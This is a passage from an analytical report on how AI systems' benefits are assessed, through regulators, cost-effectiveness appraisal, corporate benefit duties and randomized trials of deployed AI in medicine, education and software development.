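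These figures probably understate what companies know, because the FDA receives more information than it publishes and researchers usually have to work from public documents. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* relied on such documents for every AI device listed up to August 2024. Some devices also do not need an outcome trial. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and a survival study would be excessive for software that sharpens an image or measures a heart. Missing outcome evidence matters much more for software that changes which patients doctors treat. For example, a program that finds more small tumours could lead to more operations without anyone living longer.

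Companies can also stay outside the FDA's rules for medical devices, because whether a product counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, so millions of people can ask it about chest pain even though OpenAI has never had to show the FDA that its answers help them.

### Whether a product is worth paying for

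The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments and tests are worth their cost. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less than one.

Suppose the stroke software adds £50 to the cost of each patient's care and gives the average patient 0.005 QALYs, equivalent to about two days in full health. The cost per QALY is

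£50 ÷ 0.005 = £10,000.

NICE has usually considered a treatment good value if it costs less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000. At £10,000 per QALY, the software would pass easily. If it gave the average patient only 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours in full health, the software would cost £50,000 per QALY and fail.

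For its calculation, NICE has to know or estimate what happens to patients and compare that with current care. The limit on cost also partly accounts for people who never have a brain scan, because money spent on the software isn't available for their treatment. NICE's method is therefore closer to a test of social benefit than the FDA's, although it mostly leaves out effects beyond health and public spending.

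The same type of product can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In 2023 NICE reviewed AI software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Companies could already sell such software legally, but NICE concluded that the health service needed more research before using it. Hospitals already using it could continue only as part of an evaluation. NICE was more willing to accept early evidence for software that detects broken bones, and in 2025 it recommended four products for use while hospitals gathered more data. Hospitals don't have to follow this kind of guidance, so they can still buy a product that NICE hasn't recommended.

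### Federal agencies that judge their own AI

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Examples include software that diagnoses patients or helps decide who gets public housing.

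Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that states its expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Few AI rules anywhere require such a comparison. For example, if staff take 90 days to decide a disability claim, the agency might predict that AI will cut the wait to 60 days. A good assessment would also compare how often staff and the AI wrongly reject claims.

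However, the memorandum allows much weaker evidence. An agency only has to claim an expected benefit, and it can support that claim with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a few paragraphs predicting the benefit might be enough. Agencies must update their assessments periodically and have a plan to stop using AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level. But they decide what level is appropriate, so an agency could probably keep the software even if claims still took 90 days a year later.

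The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21, which replaced it under the next president, has no such rule but keeps much of the rest. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

Nobody outside the agency has to approve the assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on it, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives them a reason to grant waivers freely. Small pilot projects are exempt. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a rejected claimant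 can't use it to sue.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the rules for high-impact AI. Outsiders can only partly check this. Agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI systems and a summary of each waiver, or state that they have none. Outsiders can learn more from this than under New York City's hiring law, where a lack of disclosure could mean almost anything. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish the impact assessments themselves, so a claimant could learn that her agency uses AI without a waiver, but not whether anyone seriously compared it with the old process.

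The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the organization will use a high-risk system, whom the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The organization must then notify a national authority of the results.

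A welfare office could complete every part of this assessment for a system that helped nobody. Benefit does matter indirectly in the wider law of fundamental rights, because a government that restricts a right must show that the restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim. A voluntary Dutch template from 2021 therefore covers whether an algorithm will achieve its purpose, which the AI Act's list omits. The duty to carry out the assessment doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems also postponed it.

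### Companies with a public benefit in their charter

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit to promote. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance that benefit with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The benefit can be any positive effect on a group of people other than stockholders, and it doesn't have to exceed the harm the company does to others.

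At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, reports facts based on those standards and assesses the company's success. The maker of a medical chatbot could measure progress by the number of patients who use it, and report excellent progress without finding out whether anyone's health had improved. The company has to publish the statement or get outside certification only if its charter or bylaws require it.

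The people who are supposed to benefit can't enforce the duty, because directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company valued at $2 trillion, listing would lower the threshold from $40 billion to $2 million, greatly increasing the number of people who could sue. They would still be unlikely to win, because an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest stands unless no person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

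A company can also give up its public benefit status. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It had dropped the status by May 2024, but this was not widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. xAI has published little that helps anyone judge its benefits, and it earned no points for impact in the 2025 transparency index.

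### OpenAI's promise to report on its mission

OpenAI has promised more than Delaware's law requires, because it began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments.

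On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not profit. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to publish reports at least once a year "that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware law would have let it report every two years, and only to stockholders.

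The memorandum doesn't specify what counts as progress, what OpenAI should compare it with or who should check it. California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but a judge would have little to measure a vague report against. The state can also make the nonprofit pay for experts to review a change of control or similar transaction, but the memorandum doesn't extend this to the annual report.

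OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is hard to measure because its success depends partly on technology that the company may not have built yet. The wording has also changed since 2016, when the company aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026). The current mission doesn't mention safety, and the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argues that this will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The state commitments partly address his concern, since they require directors to judge safety questions by the mission alone. But directors who thought that faster releases would benefit humanity could still argue that the mission supported those releases.

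Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's record in September, before the company had published its first annual report. The coalition said the report was due soon and listed eight topics for it to cover, including what the safety committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face and whether the nonprofit would keep control if OpenAI sold shares to the public. The answers would show whether the nonprofit is supervising the company. None of the eight topics is about whether OpenAI's products make people better off, so a report that satisfied these critics might still contain no evidence of benefit.

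There is some evidence that the supervision is real. *Not For Private Gain* reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models, though the public knows little about when or why. Kolter is unusually independent because he sits only on the nonprofit's board, while most directors also sit on the company's. In September OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone. That met the commitment to add a second such director within a year, but nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

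OpenAI has announced that its foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas such as curing diseases and helping workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at nearly $200 billion, so this is only about 0.5% of the stake. The spending is still planned, and it will take years to learn which diseases it helped to cure. OpenAI has also published research on how people use ChatGPT. Its best evidence of benefit is probably a 2025 study with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, because it compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant.

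According to the California Attorney General, the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names both OpenAI's foundation and the company as defendants. The laws it was brought under don't require OpenAI to show that it has benefited anyone.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it has never been a nonprofit, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares on the US stock market.

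The prospectus mentions this "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In it, Anthropic also warns investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings because investors can sue over misleading ones, so this warning doesn't show that Anthropic doubts itself. But it would make it hard for an investor who later decided that Anthropic had not benefited humanity to claim that the company had guaranteed it would.

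Public stockholders will have no say in how Anthropic is run, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will keep control through a special share, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders meant to protect the company's purpose. But once the company is listed, stockholders with $2 million in shares could sue if the directors failed to balance profit with the public benefit.

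The prospectus comes closest to offering evidence of benefit when it describes Anthropic's economic research. The company publishes an index of how people use Claude across the economy and builds models to predict AI's effects. It has also committed $200 million to working with governments on the subject, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Like other usage figures, the index can't show whether people do better work with Claude than they would without it.

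Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus on those risks. Securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, so this focus is unsurprising. A second prospectus could give the public much more information about the risks, but the company would also need to publish measured results before anyone could weigh them against the benefits.

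## Trials and field studies of deployed AI systems

To learn whether people do better work with Claude than without it, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe this, because a patient who sees a doctor with an AI assistant can't also have the same visit without one. The benefit is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual.

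Simple comparisons can badly misstate an AI system's effect. If a clinic's patients recover faster after it installs an AI assistant, the end of the flu season may explain the change. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because people who choose a new tool often differ from people who don't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the early adopters of AI had been far more productive than other developers before they adopted it. If the two groups had been compared only after adoption, this earlier gap would have looked like an effect of AI.

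Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin flip decides who gets the tool, the two groups will on average be alike in age, skill, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The results of the group without the tool then show roughly how the other group would have done without it. This comparison gives only an average effect, so a chatbot that helped half its users and harmed the other half equally would appear to have no effect.

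### How many people a trial needs

A coin flip can still put more of the healthier patients in one group by luck, especially in a small trial. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of people they need in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's results vary. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% thresholds. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. To detect it, researchers need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² = 1,568 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people.

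Trials of AI often need even more people because researchers assign whole school classes, or all of a doctor's patients, to the same group. Patients of one doctor tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. With 91 patients per doctor and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.9, and the trial needs about 3,000 patients in each group.

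Recruiting that many people takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months. While He and colleagues were collecting their data, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace, a trial that recruits patients for six months, follows them for a year and takes another six months to publish would be nine or ten models behind when it came out.

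### Breast screening in Sweden

One of the largest trials of medical AI took place in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening with AI support. The AI system sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

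Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

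Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 women compared with 93, out of nearly 53,000 in each group. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University reported "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The count was lower, but this doesn't establish that AI was the reason. Confirming a 12% fall would take nearly 590,000 women in each group, according to the formula for comparing two proportions.

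The researchers had designed the trial to answer an easier question, whether AI support was acceptably close to standard reading. They decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The top of the range was 18%, so it passed. This is good evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save radiologists a lot of time without missing many more cancers, which matters in a country with too few radiologists.

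The evidence that women themselves are better off is weaker. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same low rate of false alarms. However, these detection rates include cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This evidence is not conclusive, because harmless cancers are often small and contained too. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would show directly whether women benefit, but would take many more years.

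### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics, but no clear change in recovery

Patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. Penda's AI Consult tool reads an officer's notes during the visit and warns the officer of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. OpenAI, whose staff helped write the study, reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study assigned clinicians at random, but OpenAI also funded it, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*.

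Reducing clinicians' errors doesn't always make patients healthier, because many infections clear up whatever the clinician does, and some patients never take the medicine. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore followed patients after they went home. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

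Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool helped patients recover.

It may seem odd that the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions. Because the researchers had assigned clinicians rather than patients, some clinics had very uneven groups. One had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

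| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group did better at each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on the statistical model. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That difference is large compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group, and could matter if the missing patients were the ones who got worse.

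The trial was too small to detect the effect the researchers were looking for. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 requires about 10,800 patients in each group, even before allowing for patients who share a clinician, but the researchers could analyse only about 4,700. Hospital stays and deaths were much rarer, affecting 31 patients in all. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. At the trial's recruitment rate of about 800 a week, enrolling that many would take over two years.

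Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. In the AI group, the odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds that they recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the tool improved care. But the experts rated what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that reads the notes and flags gaps will probably improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure.

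The tool seems cheap enough to be worth a larger trial. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. Those figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Practising with AI and taking the exam without it

Clinicians at Penda will have AI Consult for as long as the company keeps it, but a student has to sit exams without help. A tool that improves her homework may not improve what she can do without it.

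In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe their experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The tutoring chatbot also had correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. After each practice session, all the students took an exam on the same material without books or AI.

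| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were excellent. Many students had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers, so they practised very little. They didn't realise that this had harmed their learning. Students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than the control group, but they had not.

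The tutor's design removed the harm, but it still produced no measurable learning. The experiment covered only four sessions at one school, and a tutor that students used for a year might do better or worse. The unaided score also matters more for some purposes than others. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division, but a student who can't do the algebra will struggle to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

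The same gap may appear among experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths during the examination. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors in Poland did without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign the software at random, and other things may have changed over those months, so this is much weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment. The result still gives hospitals a reason to check occasionally how well their doctors work without the software.

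### How fast developers thought they were

The most direct evidence on whether people can judge a tool's benefit for themselves comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the evaluator METR. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, each lasting about two hours, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

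Sixteen people sounds far too few, but each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. The researchers could therefore compare developers with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
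| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they perceived. Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to people using early-2025 tools on large, demanding projects they already know very well.

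METR then began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the original study, and this time their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The 47 new developers' tasks took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

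Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and 10% less time with it. She also has two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total work from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. But she won't risk having to do the 20-hour tasks without AI, so she submits only the other eight, and the trial measures a saving of 10%.

This had started to happen even in the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant explains that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on the tasks that people keep out. As AI tools improve, this kind of trial gets harder to run, because the people who gain most from the tools are the least willing to give them up.

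Surveys are much easier, but they depend on the beliefs that proved so wrong in 2025. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some unimportant jobs quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it.

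METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

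### More code, and slightly more software

Researchers who can't run a trial can sometimes approximate one with a company's records. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, their employer told them to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average had more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

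Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. If one developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI would be a 25% rise, not 50%, because 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

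The method fails if developers change something else in the month they adopt AI, such as working longer hours. He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods miss gains that build up with practice. They regard the company's results as an upper bound for the industry because it gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

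More pull requests may or may not produce better software. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, although this only counts mistakes that somebody notices and reverses. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, bugs and review times grew several times faster than individual output.

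Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains closer to the point where people use the software. They matched more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete for a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

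| What the researchers counted | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

More new apps also appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase, and a growing share of them had almost no users.

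Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to build and prepare each release, and AI-written code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, a low value. A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives equal weight to code (c) and human effort (h):

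output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (c) and human effort (h) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling code alone raises output to 1.21, and no amount of code would raise it above 1.26.

Like the company study, this one lacks random assignment, and developers may adopt a tool just before starting a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching people on their recent activity and by checking that the method found no false effect for coding tools without AI. They couldn't see software that companies build for their own use, where some of the missing benefit may be.

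These results are more consistent with METR's than they first appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The developers in METR's 2025 trial worked on mature projects averaging more than a million lines of code, where AI seems to help least.

### When an old result still helps

By the time researchers publish a result, the AI system they tested is often out of date.

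| Study | AI system | When the data come from | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Transpara 1.7 | Screening in 2021–22, then two years of follow-up | January 2026 |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | 2025 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April–July 2025 | 2026 |
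| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, with several models | January 2024–April 2026 | July 2026 |

How quickly a result goes out of date depends on what caused it. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down depended partly on what the models of early 2025 could do, and it soon went out of date. The participant who wrote about the trial warned that anyone citing the slowdown three months later would be wrong to do so. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is about people, so it may well last longer, though nobody has reliably repeated the comparison with newer tools.

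In the Kenyan trial, the tool had little effect partly because clinicians seldom followed its advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given its most serious warning, and judged its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5%. Better advice from a newer model would not help patients whose clinicians ignore it, unless fewer bad warnings persuaded those clinicians to pay attention. A hospital considering a similar tool today should therefore plan how staff will respond to warnings, even if the tool would not use GPT-4o.

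An inexpensive test can sometimes show whether a trial's results are likely to apply to a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a later one, using stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figure was about 45% for both. A hospital with the new version can reasonably expect it to do at least as well as the old one did in the trial, but has little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

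Testing a new model on old records is much harder for a chatbot than for a program that reads mammograms. A mammogram stays the same whichever program reads it, but a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. Researchers therefore can't learn what the patient would have done by rerunning an old conversation with a new model.

Another option is to test the policy of providing the current version of a tool, instead of testing a single model. A clinic network could give the tool to a random half of its clinicians, update it as usual, and keep comparing patients' results between the two groups. After two years, the network would know whether having an up-to-date AI assistant had helped, but not which version was responsible. Clinicians who had come to rely on the tool might refuse to join the group without it, as developers in METR's study did.

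### What companies' usage reports can add

AI companies have usage records for far more people than any trial could recruit. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, analysed about 1.5 million conversations and found that more than 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. Studies of office productivity therefore miss most of this use. Anthropic's reports on Claude break down its use by occupation and distinguish people who hand over a whole task from those who work through it with the model.

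Usage data can improve trials. If a company reported that people mostly ask its chatbot about symptoms late at night, researchers would know to compare it with having no doctor available rather than with a clinic visit. It can also show whether a trial's participants resemble real users, and whether people have changed how they use a tool since the trial ended.

But the records cover only people who chose to use the product, and usually end when the conversation does.

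Benefit is difficult to estimate from usage data because the data don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate that time for each task. The estimates implied that Claude cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic acknowledged that this figure leaves out the time people spend outside the conversation checking and correcting Claude's work. The time without AI is also only Claude's guess, and the developers in METR's trial guessed wrong about how AI affected their speed on tasks they had done themselves.

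Usage records are much more informative when researchers can link them to later outcomes. Demirer and colleagues could trace AI's effect from lines of code to releases because they combined Microsoft's records of who used its tools with public data on what those developers produced. The maker of a medical chatbot could also run an experiment, because it controls who gets each new version. It could give a random half of consenting users a version that asks more questions about their symptoms, then ask all of them a week later whether they had seen a doctor and whether they had recovered. This would show whether the new version was better than the old one, but not whether either was better than no chatbot.

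## Why gains to users do not add up to a verified social benefit

If a new medical chatbot sends more people to the doctor, other patients may wait longer for an appointment. A company that tested the chatbot on a random half of its users would learn nothing about those patients. The effect on them counts towards the chatbot's social benefit, but trials of users usually leave it out.

Even perfect data would solve only part of the problem, because people would still disagree about whose gains matter most, and an AI system can change what its users want.

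### Job offers that come at someone else's expense

Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI writing tool. Applicants with the tool get 14 of the jobs (a 28% success rate) and the others get 6 (12%), so the trial shows a gain of 16 percentage points. But without the tool, each half would have got about 10 jobs, so the users' four extra jobs came from the other applicants. If all 100 had the tool, employers would still hire 20 people.

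The trial misleads despite its random assignment, because the tool also affected the applicants who didn't have it.

Researchers can detect this by giving the tool to different shares of people in different places. The table extends the example, assuming that an applicant with the tool is always 2⅓ times as likely to get a job as one without it.

| Applicants with the tool | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Gain a trial would show | Total hired |
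|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | – | 20 |
| 25 | 35% | 15% | 20 points | 20 |
| 50 | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 20 |
| 75 | 23% | 10% | 13 points | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | – | – | 20 |

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job counselling for young French graduates. For each of 235 local job markets, they randomly set the share of graduates who would be offered counselling at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which graduates in each market would get the offer.

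After eight months, graduates who were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same areas who were not, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. But the graduates who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas with no counselling. The net gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In the most competitive job markets, the loss to graduates without the offer was 7.7 points. Researchers running an ordinary trial within each area would have seen only the 2.5-point difference and reported it as a success.

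*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial with 480,948 people joining an online job platform. Those who got software that corrected their writing were 8% more likely to be hired, and their employers were just as satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell to what extent these jobs came at other people's expense. They expect the effect to be small because the newcomers were competing with established workers. That competition might spread the losses thinly over many people, but it wouldn't reduce the total.

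*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in online retail and warns that the effects may change once competing platforms use similar tools.

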